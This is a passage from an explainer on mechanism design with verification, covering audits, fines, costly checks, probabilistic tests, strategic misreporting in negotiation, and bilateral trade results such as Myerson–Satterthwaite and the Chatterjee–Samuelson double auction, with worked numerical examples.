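*Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) obtains a similar result with a simpler procedure, in which each agent only reports a state and presents one piece of evidence. The paper also covers evidence that reduces an agent's payoff when presented, and hard evidence is a special case of this. A slight dislike of lying can act as such evidence, since it makes a false statement slightly worse for the agent than a true one.

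### When the designer doesn't need to commit

The challenge mechanism works only if the designer really would collect the penalties, but other designers could do without any commitment. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) study an agent that chooses which evidence to disclose. The agent always wants the highest possible reward, while the decision-maker wants the reward to fit the agent's type. They show that, under natural conditions on the evidence and the prominence of truth, the outcome is the same whether the decision-maker commits to a reward policy in advance or picks the reward after seeing the evidence.

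The sale with five possible values, in which half of the buyers had proof, shows why. The arbiter estimated a silent buyer's value at about 6.86. Suppose a designer wants to minimize the average squared error of its estimates and can commit to any estimate *x* for silent buyers. Buyers who can prove their value stay silent if it is above *x* and show their proof otherwise.

| Estimate for a silent buyer | Average squared error over all buyers |
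| --- | --- |
| 6 | 6.00 |
| 6.86 | 5.49 |
| 8 | 6.40 |
| 10 | 12.00 |

The designer's best estimate to commit to is the one the arbiter reached without committing. Changing the estimate, *x*, can affect which buyers show their proof, but only buyers with a value of exactly *x* are on the verge of switching. The designer already estimates their values correctly, so it gains nothing by influencing their choice. Its best estimate is therefore the average value of the buyers who stay silent.

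A designer that cares more about deterring silence than about accuracy does need to commit. It could announce that it will treat every silent buyer as a 10-buyer and charge 6. A 10-buyer that stayed silent would then gain 4 instead of 5.57, the same as it gains by being honest. But among buyers without proof, a 6-buyer would gain nothing instead of 1.57, and an 8-buyer would gain 2 instead of 3.57. Without a commitment, the designer would have a reason to lower the price once the silent buyers arrived, because it would know that their average value was well below 10.

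Both versions of this example take it as given which buyers have proof. In one of the models in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026), an agent with private information has to search for evidence. Suppose every buyer in the sale could search for free and had an even chance of finding proof of its value. The 2-, 4- and 6-buyers would search, but the 8- and 10-buyers would have no reason to. The same buyers would stay silent as before, so the price for silence would still be about 4.43. But a 10-buyer that never searched would have no proof, so it would have nothing to hand over even if a rule compelled buyers to disclose all their evidence.

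## Checks that are costly, random or mistaken

In the original sale, a buyer gains 3 by claiming that a good worth 10 to it is worth only 4. Suppose the seller can now hire an investigator to find out the true value. Each investigation costs money, so the seller would rather not check every claim. How often it has to check depends on how much a buyer loses when caught lying.

### How often to check

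Suppose a lie gains an agent *g* compared with honesty. With probability *q* a check exposes the lie, and the agent then loses the gain and pays a fine *F*. Its expected gain from lying is (1 − *q*)*g* − *qF*, so lying doesn't pay when

*q* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*).

For the buyer, *g* is 3. A fine of 12 deters the lie if the seller checks one claim in five. If the law caps the fine at 4, the seller has to check 3/7 of the claims, or about 43%. With no fine at all, it has to check every one. (The agent with the phantom letter for H kept the benefit of its lie even after discovery, so there the expected fine alone had to outweigh the gain.)

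The seller doesn't know which claims are false, so it has to base the rate for each claim on the buyer that would gain most from making it. Here that is the 10-buyer, which gains half the amount by which it understates its value. With a fine of 4, the rates are as follows.

| Claimed value | Gain to a 10-buyer | Lowest rate of checking that deters it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 43% |
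| 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 8 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

If the five values are equally common and every buyer is honest, the seller checks about 29% of them.

The same formula appears in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026), where students report their own scores on a home exam and the teacher can call some of them in for a supervised retake. Scores run from 0 to 1. The teacher picks a floor, gives at least that grade to everyone not caught cheating, and checks only reports above it. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and a student caught cheating gets 0. A student who deserves 0.3 but claims 0.8 gains 0.3 over the floor if unchecked and loses 0.5 if caught, so the teacher checks the claim with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375. The student's expected grade from lying is then 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as the floor grade for an honest report.

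Meir and colleagues prove that for any rule under which honesty is always a best choice and honest students never lose marks, some choice of floor does at least as well on both the number of checks and the generosity of the grades. On the distribution of American SAT scores, checking 20% of students is enough to keep the average overpayment below 5% of the grade, even if a cheat can't get less than 0. But if some students deserve 0, their fine for lying is zero, so a teacher who wants no overpayment at all has to check everyone.

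If fines are larger, the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the number of agents. A seller with 1,000 buyers and a fine of 2,997 could check one claim in a thousand, or about one buyer in total. Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, prove a general result of this kind for agents whose possible types are bounded. Their rules also make honesty the obvious choice, even for an agent that can't reason through what the others might do.

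A fixed number of checks deters lying less reliably, because each liar makes lying safer for the others. Suppose that five of a seller's twenty buyers value the good at 4, that the rest value it at 10, and that the seller can investigate three claims of 4. If one buyer lies, there are six such claims, and the liar's 1/2 chance of being caught is enough to deter the lie when the fine is 4. If three buyers lie, there are eight claims and the chance falls to 3/8, which is too low to deter any of them. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a principal that can audit only some of the agents asking it for money or another divisible good. The principal's best rule combines random audits of requests above a cutoff with changes to the amounts it hands out, which reduce the gain from lying.

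### Fines that fall on honest agents

An infinite fine deters lying at any positive rate of checking, which is why Zlotkin and Rosenschein could ignore how likely discovery was. But their checks never made a mistake. Suppose that a check on an honest agent wrongly convicts it with probability *e*, and that the agent gains *h* from the deal. It takes part only if

*h* ≥ *qeF*.

If the fine is infinite and both probabilities are above zero, no finite gain is enough, so every honest agent stays away.

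Mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid. In a working paper on tax enforcement, Slemrod and a co-author (1988) treat the income an auditor would assess as random, because the details of the tax code are vague and auditors' judgments vary. An honest taxpayer therefore can't be certain that an auditor will agree with their return.

Wrongful convictions also weaken deterrence, because honesty no longer guarantees that an agent avoids the fine. If checks always expose real lies, the rate needed rises to

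*q* ≥ *g* / (*g* + (1 − *e*)*F*).

In the sale, the risk falls on honest 4-buyers, because they make the claims that the seller has reason to check. Each gains 1 from the deal. The table sets *e* at 5% and shows such a buyer's expected fines if the seller checks no more than it has to, and if it checks half the claims regardless of the fine.

| Fine | Lowest rate that deters | Expected fine at that rate | Expected fine at a rate of 1/2 |
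| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 44% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 21% | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 3.1% | 0.15 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 0.16 | 25.00 |

If the seller checks at a fixed rate of 1/2, honest 4-buyers leave once the fine exceeds 40. If the seller checks less often as the fine rises, the buyers' expected loss never exceeds 0.16 and they stay. A very large fine can therefore tolerate some mistakes if checks are rare enough. But the designer can't always choose how often to check. In the delivery problem, a weighted coin determines how often an agent has to hand over a letter, and the coin's weight is already set for another purpose.

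The calculation also assumes that buyers care only about their average payoff and can pay the fine. A cautious buyer might refuse a small chance of losing 1,000, and a buyer with less than 1,000 can lose only what it owns. A 2-buyer gains nothing from the deal, so it leaves if there is any risk of conviction.

Meir and colleagues add that some agents will misreport even where honesty is best for them, because they make a mistake or don't understand the rules. They also consider checks that are right only on average, like a retake on which a good student has a bad day. The teacher can't then be sure that anyone cheated. Their simplest solution is never to convict anyone. The teacher checks a report *r* with probability *r*. A student she doesn't check gets *r* + 1/4, and one she does check gets 2*s* − 3/4, where *s* is the score on the retake. If the student's true average is *t*, its expected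 grade is

(1 − *r*)(*r* + 1/4) + *r*(2*t* − 3/4) = 1/4 + 2*rt* − *r*²,

which is highest at *r* = *t*. A student with a true average of 0.6 expects 0.61 by reporting it and 0.57 by claiming 0.8. An unlucky retake still costs an honest student something, but the student does at least as well as it deserves on average. The price is a lot of checking, in this case of 60% of the students who report 0.6, and grades that are up to a quarter of the scale too generous.

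### Which claims to check

The table of rates for the sale put the most checks on the lowest claims, because those lower the price. Lenders also check the lowest claims most. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm whose project has an uncertain return. Only the firm sees the return unless it pays for an audit, which is always accurate. The two sides agree beforehand when to audit and how much the firm will pay in each case.

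The payment has to be the same whenever there is no audit. If it varied with the firm's unverified report, the firm would always make the report that required the smallest payment. When there is an audit, the payment and the cost of the audit must total less than this fixed sum, or the firm wouldn't ask for one. Townsend shows that the best contract of this kind audits only low returns. It resembles ordinary debt, in which the firm either pays a fixed amount or declares bankruptcy and opens its books.

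Suppose the return is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 with equal probability and an audit costs the firm 0.5. The firm promises to pay 5 or, if it can't, to be audited and hand over whatever is left after the audit. It pays 1.5 after a return of 2, 3.5 after a return of 4, and 5 otherwise, so the lender receives 4 on average and two outcomes in five lead to an audit. A firm with a return of 10 gains nothing by declaring bankruptcy, because the audit would find the money. Now suppose the lender is entitled to two thirds of the return instead, which also gives it 4 on average. A firm with a return of 10 could then pay less by reporting any lower return, so four outcomes in five need an audit. Townsend uses this kind of reasoning to explain why closely held firms issue bonds and why insurance policies leave small losses uncovered.

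These audits are certain, so they work without fines. Townsend also shows that auditing at random can be better for both sides, and calls this a major criticism of his fixed scheme. If the firm can lose more than the money it hid, the lender can skip some audits and still meet the deterrence condition.

Rewarding agents whose claims prove true can reduce checking further. In the sale with a fine of 4, a buyer that claims a value of 4 pays 3, and the seller checks 3/7 of such claims. Suppose the seller instead checks 1/3 of them, and the buyer pays 4 if nobody checks and only 1 if a check confirms its claim. A buyer whose value really is 4 still pays 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3 on average. A buyer whose value is 10 gains 6 by claiming 4 if nobody checks. If the seller checks, the buyer pays the honest price of 6 plus the fine of 4, and gains nothing. Its average gain from lying is therefore 2/3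 × 6 = 4, the same as from honesty, so checking 1/3 of such claims is enough.

Fagart and Picard (1999), in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing*, find a similar pattern in insurance, where the customer is risk-averse. For one standard type of risk aversion, if the insurer has verified the claim, the best policy fully covers each further unit of damage above a threshold. An unverified claim carries an extra deductible, which shrinks as the damage grows.

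### Choosing a winner without fines

Some decision-makers can't use money to deter lying. A funding agency with one grant wants to give it to the researcher who will make the best use of it, and every applicant wants it. The agency can investigate an applicant at a cost, but the worst it can do to a liar is refuse the grant.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, show that the best rule for an agency awarding a grant picks a *favored agent* and a threshold. Each agent reports how much the agency would gain by giving it the grant, and the agency subtracts the cost of checking that agent. If the resulting figures for all the other agents are below the threshold, the favored agent gets the grant without a check. Otherwise the agency checks the agent with the highest figure and gives it the grant if its report was true.

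In an example with two applicants, each applicant's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each check costs 0.08. The critical value *t*\* is the point up to which the area under the favored agent's distribution function equals the cost of a check. Here that area is *t*\*²/2, so *t*\* is 0.4, and the threshold is *t*\* minus the cost of a check, or 0.32. If applicant 1 is the favored agent, it gets the grant without a check whenever applicant 2 reports less than 0.4. If applicant 2 reports more, the agency checks whichever report is higher.

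| Rule | Chance of a check | Average value of the winner, net of checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always choose applicant 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Always check the higher report | 1 | 0.587 |
| Favor applicant 1 unless applicant 2 reports over 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.593 |
| Favor applicant 1 unless applicant 2 reports over 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.608 |
| Know both values for free | 0 | 0.667 |

Neither applicant can gain by lying. When applicant 2 reports less than 0.4, applicant 1 wins whatever applicant 1 reports. In every other case, the agency checks the highest report and denies that applicant the grant if the report is false. The agency saves money by checking only when a report could change the result, but applicant 1 sometimes beats a better rival, for instance when applicant 1 is worth 0.1 and applicant 2 is worth 0.3.

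This rule gives applicants a reason to be hard to check. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that an agent is more likely to be favored if it costs more to check. If applicant 2 could raise its checking cost from 0.08 to 0.18, its critical value would be 0.6 and its threshold 0.42, so the agency would favor it instead. Its chance of getting the grant would rise from 42% to 58% without it proving anything or lying.

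In other cases the decision-maker learns the truth at no cost, but only after the decision. An employer eventually learns how good a new employee is and, in Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's example, can punish a false claim by firing the employee or refusing a promotion. By then the employee has already gained something from the job. If an agent keeps part of its gain even when its lie is certain to be exposed, checking more often won't stop it from lying, so the rules have to reduce what a false claim can win.

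Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, find that when the principal can check a claim only after choosing a winner, and can impose only a limited penalty, the best way to choose depends on the number of candidates. With many, the principal shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks from the list at random. Suppose the penalty destroys 60% of the value of the job. A weak candidate that claims to be strong is sure to be shortlisted but keeps only 40% of the value if it wins. If the principal shortlists 40% of the candidates that admit to being weak, a weak candidate does just as well by being honest. With few candidates, the highest claim wins, but the principal limits how high or low a claim can count, which limits how much a lie can improve a candidate's chances.

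### Paying for observed work

If a claim is about the cost of doing a job, the principal can wait until the job is done and base the payment on what it observes. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, apply this to a scheduling problem in which the principal wants all the tasks finished as early as possible. Each machine has a different owner, and only that owner knows how long the machine takes to do each task.

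Suppose there are three identical tasks. Machine A needs 2 hours for each and machine B needs 3, and each hour of work costs the machine's owner 1. The best schedule gives A two tasks and B one, and finishes after 4 hours, while B alone would need 9. The principal reimburses A's hours and pays a bonus of 9 minus the finishing time, so A earns 1 for each hour it saves. If A is honest, the bonus is 5.

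Now A claims to need 6 hours per task. The best schedule on these figures gives A one task and B two, and finishes after 6 hours. If the principal pays based on claims, it reimburses A for 6 hours and adds a bonus of 3. A actually works for 2 hours, so it gains 7. If the principal instead pays based on what it observes, it reimburses only 2 hours, and the bonus is still 3 because B takes 6 hours to do its two tasks. A then gains 3, less than it would have gained by being honest. Understating its time doesn't help A either. If it claimed to need only 0.9 hours per task, it would get all three tasks, take 6 hours, and again gain 3.

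With payments of this form, Nisan and Ronen obtain the earliest possible finish, but the time needed to find the schedule can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For a restricted version, they give a fast method that comes as close to the earliest finish as the designer likes.

The method relies on observed hours accurately measuring cost. A could claim 6 hours, do the task in 2, and leave the machine idle for the other 4. In Nisan and Ronen's model this is pointless, because every hour a machine spends on a task costs its owner the same, even if the machine is idle. If idling were free, the principal would see the 6 hours it expected and reimburse them all, and A would gain 7 again. A machine can always appear slower than it is, but not faster. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (Brânzei and Procaccia, 2014) accordingly uses scheduling as its example of a setting in which agents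 can overstate their times but not understate them.

### Lies that a check may miss

A check can also fail to expose a lie, and small lies are usually the easiest to miss. *Mechanism Design* (Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, 2012) studies rules where an agent's chance of being caught lying depends on both its true type and the type it reports. According to the summary in *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015), these checks, combined with payments, can make almost any allocation rule truthful if every agent has a positive chance of being caught in even a negligible lie and the penalty is large enough.

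The fine needed to deter lying depends on how quickly the chance of detection falls as lies get smaller. Suppose a buyer whose true value is 10 understates it by *d* and gains *d*/2. If the chance of exposure is *d*/10, a fine of 5 deters every lie, because the gain and the risk shrink together. If the chance is *d*²/100, the risk shrinks faster than the gain, and no single finite fine deters every lie. A fine of 12 makes a claim of 4 unprofitable, since the chance of exposure is then 36%, but understating by less than about 3.6 is still profitable. The buyer does best by claiming about 8.1, which raises its expected gain by 0.48. In this case, a demand for proof would make lies smaller but would not eliminate them.

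*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) examines where these chances come from. The principal hears the agent's claim, chooses a pass–fail test, and decides what to do after seeing the result. For example, an online shop might ask for a student ID before giving a discount. How easily one type can pass for another depends on the test, so the principal partly controls the chances. The agent can also fail on purpose without the principal knowing, so a test that only 10-buyers can pass has the same weakness as the resale contract.

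Suppose four fifths of the shop's customers are students who value a good at 4, and the rest value it at 10. Students always pass the test, and others pass with probability *α*. Anyone who fails gets nothing. The shop charges students 4. Another customer that claims to be a student gains 6 if it passes, so it will pay a full price *p* as long as

10 − *p* ≥ 6*α*.

The shop can charge at most 10 − 6*α*. If the test is worthless, *α* is 1 and everyone pays 4. If half of the impostors pass, the full price is 7, and with a perfect test it is 10. Ball and Kattwinkel find that, in general, the outcome moves steadily in the same way, from the usual result without verification to one where the seller takes all the gains from trade. In the original sale, proof restored the buyer's equal share. Here an honest customer is left with less as proof improves, because the seller designs both the test and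 the prices.

### Would the checker still check?

All these rules depend on the checker doing what it announced. But if the rules work, every check just confirms an honest report. Suppose the grant applicants report 0.3 and 0.7. The agency is supposed to spend 0.08 on checking the second report. If it is confident that the report is honest, it would rather save the money and award the grant. Applicants that foresee this have no reason to be honest.

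In the sale, suppose the seller has made no commitment to check, each check costs it 1, and it receives the fine of 4. Exposing a liar then brings in 7, which is the 3 the buyer underpaid plus the fine. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if at least one in seven claims of 4 is false. If fewer are false, the seller stops checking and more 10-buyers lie. If more are false, it checks every claim of 4 and the 10-buyers stop lying. In the only stable outcome, the seller checks 3/7 of these claims and 1/7 of them are lies. With equal numbers of 4-buyers and 10-buyers, this means one 10-buyer in six lies.

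The seller checks as often as it would have under a commitment, but some buyers now lie. If the fine goes to the state, exposing a liar brings the seller only 3, so checking is worthwhile only when at least a third of the claims are false, and half of the 10-buyers lie. If a check costs more than 3, the seller never checks and all the 10-buyers lie. A seller that wants buyers to believe it will check could hire an outside auditor, pay it in advance, and let a public lottery pick which claims to check. Skipping a check would then save the seller no money.

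## Payoffs that cannot be checked

In the original sale, the buyer could use the resale contract to support a claim about its payoffs, because they followed from a third party's agreement to pay 10 for the good, which other people could verify. Other people can also verify letters, invoices and offers from rival suppliers. Now suppose the good is a painting that the buyer wants to hang at home. It would pay up to 10 because of how much it likes the painting, and no document records that. An investigator could read all the buyer's contracts and accounts without learning whether its limit was 10 or 4.

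People lie in negotiations both about outside facts and about their own preferences. Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game*, mention car buyers who claim that another dealer made them a much better offer. This can work, but it often leaves the other side feeling abused. Gratch and his co-authors consider lying about what one wants more effective. In their example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at $5, while she values apples at $10 each and oranges at nothing. If both are honest, a fair deal gives her two apples and him the rest, so each gets fruit they value at $20. If she says she likes all fruit equally, three pieces each looks fair. She then takes the apples, worth $30 to her, and he gets the oranges, worth $15 to him. A dealer can ask to see a rival offer, but the man cannot ask for proof of what she likes.

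### What past choices can show

Even if an agent's preferences leave no record, its past choices can be evidence of them. If the buyer recently paid 9 for a similar painting, it probably values this one at 9 or more. But the earlier purchase, like the resale contract, gives only a lower limit on the buyer's value, and a buyer that wants a low price has no reason to mention it.

A refusal is more useful to the buyer, because turning down a similar painting at 5 suggests that it values such paintings at no more than 5. However, a buyer can refuse a painting just to create this evidence. Suppose later sellers, whose costs are always 2, treat a refusal at price *r* as proof that the buyer's value is at most *r*. A buyer with a true value of 10 gives up 10 − *r* by refusing. It can then claim a value of *r* in each later sale, which lowers the price by (10 − *r*)/2. Whatever *r* is, the buyer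 recovers its loss after two later sales and profits from a third. A past refusal is therefore good evidence from a buyer that expects to make only one more purchase, but not from one that buys paintings every month.

Even when no agent is acting to mislead, payoff estimates based on behavior are only approximate, and small errors can greatly change the outcome. *A Computational Characterization of Multiagent Games with Fallacious Rewards* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) gives an example with two players, each of whom can cooperate or be aggressive. Both get 10 if they cooperate and −10 if they are both aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it gets 9 and the other gets −9. Cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. Suppose, however, that both players believe mutual cooperation gives each of them 8 and the victim of aggression gets −11. No figure is off by more than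 2, but aggression now looks better whatever the other player does, so both choose it and get −10.

### Claiming an easier goal

An agent can also lie about what it is trying to achieve. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, study agents that want the world to be in a certain condition. One agent's actions can have side effects on another's goals. For instance, a husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car is parked, and his wife wants to drive to a baseball game. When she takes the car, she unintentionally clears the garage for him.

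Their main example of a lie involves two agents that rearrange colored blocks on a table. Agent 1 wants a black block on top of a gray one in one slot, and agent 2 wants a white block on top of a gray one in another. Picking up a block or putting one down counts as one operation, and each agent would need eight operations alone. Together they need eight in total, because one can hold the black block out of the way (two operations) while the other does the remaining six. If both are honest, a fair coin decides who does which job, so each expects to perform four operations instead of eight, a gain of 4.

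Agent 1 now says that it wants the black block on any other block, gray or not. It could apparently achieve this alone with two operations, so it won't agree to do more than two. The only possible deal is for agent 1 to hold the black block and agent 2 to do everything else. Agent 1 does two operations instead of eight, so its true gain is 6, while agent 2's gain falls from 4 to 2. Agent 1 also gets what it really wanted, because the only arrangement that satisfies both agent 2's goal and agent 1's stated goal has the black block on a gray one.

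Agent 2 might wonder why agent 1 agreed to a deal that apparently gained it nothing. Agent 1 can avoid this problem with a different lie, saying that it wants one of the slots empty and nothing on top of the black block. It then appears to need four operations to achieve this by itself. The agents reach the same deal, but now each appears to gain 2.

An all-or-nothing deal could keep a postman from gaining by hiding a letter, because the postman still had to deliver it. Here the other agent does the hidden work, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein find that these two lies benefit the liar under every type of deal they consider.

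Lies of this kind can also benefit the liar when the agents' goals conflict. Suppose each agent wants a different stack of blocks reversed and the other stack left alone. Reversing either stack takes one agent eight operations, but two agents working together need only two each. They toss a fair coin and both work on the winner's stack. The winner gains 8 − 2 = 6 and the loser loses 2, so each agent's expected gain is 2.

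Agent 1 now says it would be just as happy with a different arrangement, which it could reach alone in six operations. Since it appears to have less to gain from winning, the rules give it a 4/7 chance of winning so that both agents have equal declared gains. Its true gain is

4/7 × 6 − 3/7 × 2 = 18/7 ≈ 2.57,

and agent 2's gain falls to about 1.43. Agent 2 could call the bluff by proposing the other arrangement, but reaching it would take more work than reversing agent 1's stack together.

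In both examples, Agent 1 claimed only that it didn't mind something, which would be hard to prove. Requiring proof would also exclude an agent that really didn't mind.

### Understating worth

Zlotkin and Rosenschein then consider agents that know each other's goals but not each other's *worth*, the highest cost an agent would bear to reach its goal. For example, two drivers at an intersection can tell from the lanes where each wants to go, but not how long each is willing to wait.

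Suppose the agents announce worths of *w*₁ and *w*₂, and that a joint plan for both goals costs *T* in total. If the rules give each agent the same declared surplus (worth minus cost), agent 1's share of the work is

(*T* + *w*₁ − *w*₂) / 2.

Each unit that agent 1 takes off its announced worth therefore saves it half a unit of work, just as each unit the buyer took off its claim lowered the price by half a unit. If both agents announce too little, their announced worths total less than *T* and there is no deal.

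To limit this, Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the cost to each agent of reaching its goal alone, which both agents know. If both announce that their goals are worth at least this much to them, they bargain as usual. If only one does, that agent can make the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer or pursue its own goal alone. If neither does, a *strict* mechanism ends the talks, while a *tolerant* one lets them bargain anyway.

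Suppose each agent's goal costs 8 to achieve alone, a joint plan for both goals costs 10, and each goal is truly worth 12 to its agent. If both agents are honest, each does 5 units of work. If only agent 1 lies and announces a worth of 8, it does just 3 units. Agent 2 has the same reason to announce 8, and if both do so, each again does 5. Neither gains by going lower, because the other could then make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. For example, if agent 1 announced 7, agent 2 could offer a deal in which agent 1 does 7 units of work. When both announce 8, neither is worse off than if both had been honest, and no work is wasted.

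This works less well if both agents have a true worth of 6, so neither would pursue its goal alone. They could still share the joint plan for a surplus of 1 each, but the strict mechanism ends the talks. The tolerant mechanism allows the deal, but agent 1 can announce 4, do 4 units of work instead of 5, and take the whole surplus. If both try this, there is no deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest that agents may not try it, because they don't know each other's worth.

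In their conclusion, Zlotkin and Rosenschein say they constructed incentive-compatible mechanisms for unknown worths. But in their analysis they describe the mechanism as not incentive compatible, and the example confirms this, since an agent with a worth of 12 does best to announce 8. Under the rule they found, lying often does little harm. They report no incentive-compatible mechanism for unknown goals.

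### When the liar knows an honest partner's payoffs

More generally, changing the bargaining rule may not help. Suppose two agents agree on a rule that selects a deal based only on their stated payoffs and the no-deal outcome. Agent 1 states its payoffs honestly, and agent 2 knows them. Agent 2 can then work out which deal the rule would select for each payoff function it could have, and claim the one that leads to the deal it likes best.

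In the original sale, the price was halfway between the buyer's claim and the seller's cost of 2. A buyer that wants to pay *p* therefore claims a value of 2*p* − 2. To pay 2.50, for example, it claims 3. Under a different pricing rule, the buyer could still work out which claim leads to the price it wants.

Some rules give agents no reason to lie, even when their payoffs cannot be checked. If a coin toss decides which agent chooses the outcome, the winner wants its true favorite and the loser has no say, so neither gains by lying. But this rule can give both agents much lower expected payoffs than a compromise would. Suppose one outcome gives agent 1 a payoff of 10 and agent 2 nothing, a second does the reverse, and a compromise gives each 8. Each agent's expected payoff from the coin toss is only 5.

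The assumptions suggest other remedies. If the seller's cost were private, the buyer wouldn't know how low a claim it could safely make. If the buyer had to make the same claim to many sellers with different costs, it would lose some deals by making a very low claim. An agent that could read its partner's goals directly would not have to rely on claims. The partner also may not believe every claim, which reduces the number of admissible deals.

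*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) shows how much that last restriction can do. Suppose two agents divide 100 units of money. Both obviously want more, so neither can lie about that, but they can lie about their attitude to risk. An agent whose payoff from *x* is √*x* is cautious, because it values a 50% chance of getting 100 the same as getting 25 for certain. If the other agent's payoff is the amount it receives, Nash's rule maximizes √*x* × (100 − *x*) and gives the cautious agent only a third of the money. The cautious agent gets half if it claims not to mind risk.

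*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) explains that if nobody would believe an agent that claimed to enjoy risk, its best strategy is to claim to be risk-neutral, whatever the other agent does. The agents' true attitudes to risk then no longer affect the outcome, and with a single good they get equal shares.

With several goods, an agent can also lie about which it prefers, and no claim is best in all circumstances. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, nevertheless found equilibria in which each agent claims that every good is worth a fixed amount per unit to it. The agents end up with the goods they would have had if each had started with half of everything and traded at market prices. Kıbrıs extends this to more agents and to agents that start with different amounts, but warns that other results of such lying can be wasteful.

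### Games with false payoffs

A false statement about payoffs can also change what the other side does when there is no deal to negotiate. In an example from Procaccia and Rosenschein, the players announce their payoffs and then choose their moves. The true payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first in each cell.

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 goes up | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
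| Player 1 goes down | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

Player 1 does better by going down than up, whatever player 2 does. If player 2 knows this, it goes left and each gets 1. But suppose player 1 claims that going down would give it −1 whichever way player 2 goes. Player 2 then expects player 1 to go up, and so goes right. Player 1 instead goes down and gets 2, while player 2 gets 0 and discovers the lie only after moving.

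With two players, a computer can quickly determine whether some lie would get the liar more than a given payoff. Procaccia and Rosenschein show that this problem is NP-complete with three or more players, and therefore hard in the worst case. They suggest that lying may then be less of a concern, but a liar only has to solve the case it faces, which may be easy. They leave open how hard the average case is.

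Some lies help both players. In another of their games, both players get 1 if they are honest, because player 2 expects player 1 to choose a safe move and responds accordingly. If player 1 makes a false announcement, player 2 chooses differently and both get 9. If a demand for proof blocked the lie, each would get 8 less.

### When neither side's payoffs are public

The original buyer knew exactly how low it could go because the seller's cost was public. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, study a single sale in which each side knows only its own figure. They prove that under certain conditions, no bargaining rules can ensure that the two always trade when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost and never otherwise. The conditions are:

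- The value and the cost are independent of each other, and each can fall anywhere in some range.
- The two ranges overlap.
- Each side cares only about its average gain, in money.
- Each side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, given what it knows about its own figure.
- Nobody else contributes money.

The result also covers rules under which the agents lie. By the revelation principle, it is enough to show that no rule under which they tell the truth works.

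Suppose the value and the cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A buyer with value *v* could claim a slightly lower value. It would trade about as often and pay the same as a buyer who really had that value, but it would gain slightly more from each trade. To keep buyers honest, the rules must therefore let a buyer's expected gain rise with its value, at a rate equal to its chance of trading. If every worthwhile trade takes place, this chance is *v*, the probability that the seller's cost is below *v*. The expected gain must then be at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.

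By the same reasoning, sellers must also gain 1/6 on average to be honest. The two sides therefore need 1/3 in total, but all the worthwhile trades together produce only 1/6 on average. Someone else would have to supply the missing 1/6.

Whether every worthwhile trade can be achieved depends on which costs and values are possible. Suppose the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, with equal probability. The only worthwhile trade is between a cost of 1 and a value of 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces only that trade, without any reports. But Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that this is no longer possible if there is even a small chance of the figures in between.

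The theorem also doesn't apply to the original sale. The cost of 2 is public, so every worthwhile trade would happen at a fixed price of 2, although the buyer would get all the gain. Sales were lost in the earlier example with partial proof because the designer insisted on splitting the gain equally.

### Splitting the difference between two bids

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple set of rules for this problem. The buyer and the seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

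With both figures equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which a seller with cost *c* and a buyer with value *v* name

seller: 2*c*/3 + 1/4, buyer: 2*v*/3 + 1/12.

To see why this is best for the seller, suppose it asks for *a*. The buyer's bids are spread evenly from 1/12 to 3/4. Raising *a* slightly gains the seller half the increase whenever the bid is above *a*, which is proportional to (3/4 − *a*)/2. But it also loses the sales in which the bid was only just high enough, each of which would have gained the seller *a* − *c*. The two effects balance when

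*a* − *c* = (3/4 − *a*)/2,

which gives *a* = 2*c*/3 + 1/4. The buyer's bid follows in the same way.

A buyer with a value of 0.8 therefore bids about 0.62, and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks about 0.52, so they trade at about 0.57. If the buyer's value is 0.6, it bids only 0.48 and they walk away from a gain of 0.2. In general, the agents trade only when

*v* − *c* ≥ 1/4.

The buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost half the time, but the agents trade only 9/32 of the time. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades. These are the ones with the smallest gains, so the loss is smaller than it seems. The average gain is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if no trades were missed, so the agents capture

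(9/64) ÷ (1/6) = 27/32,

or about 84%, of the possible gains.

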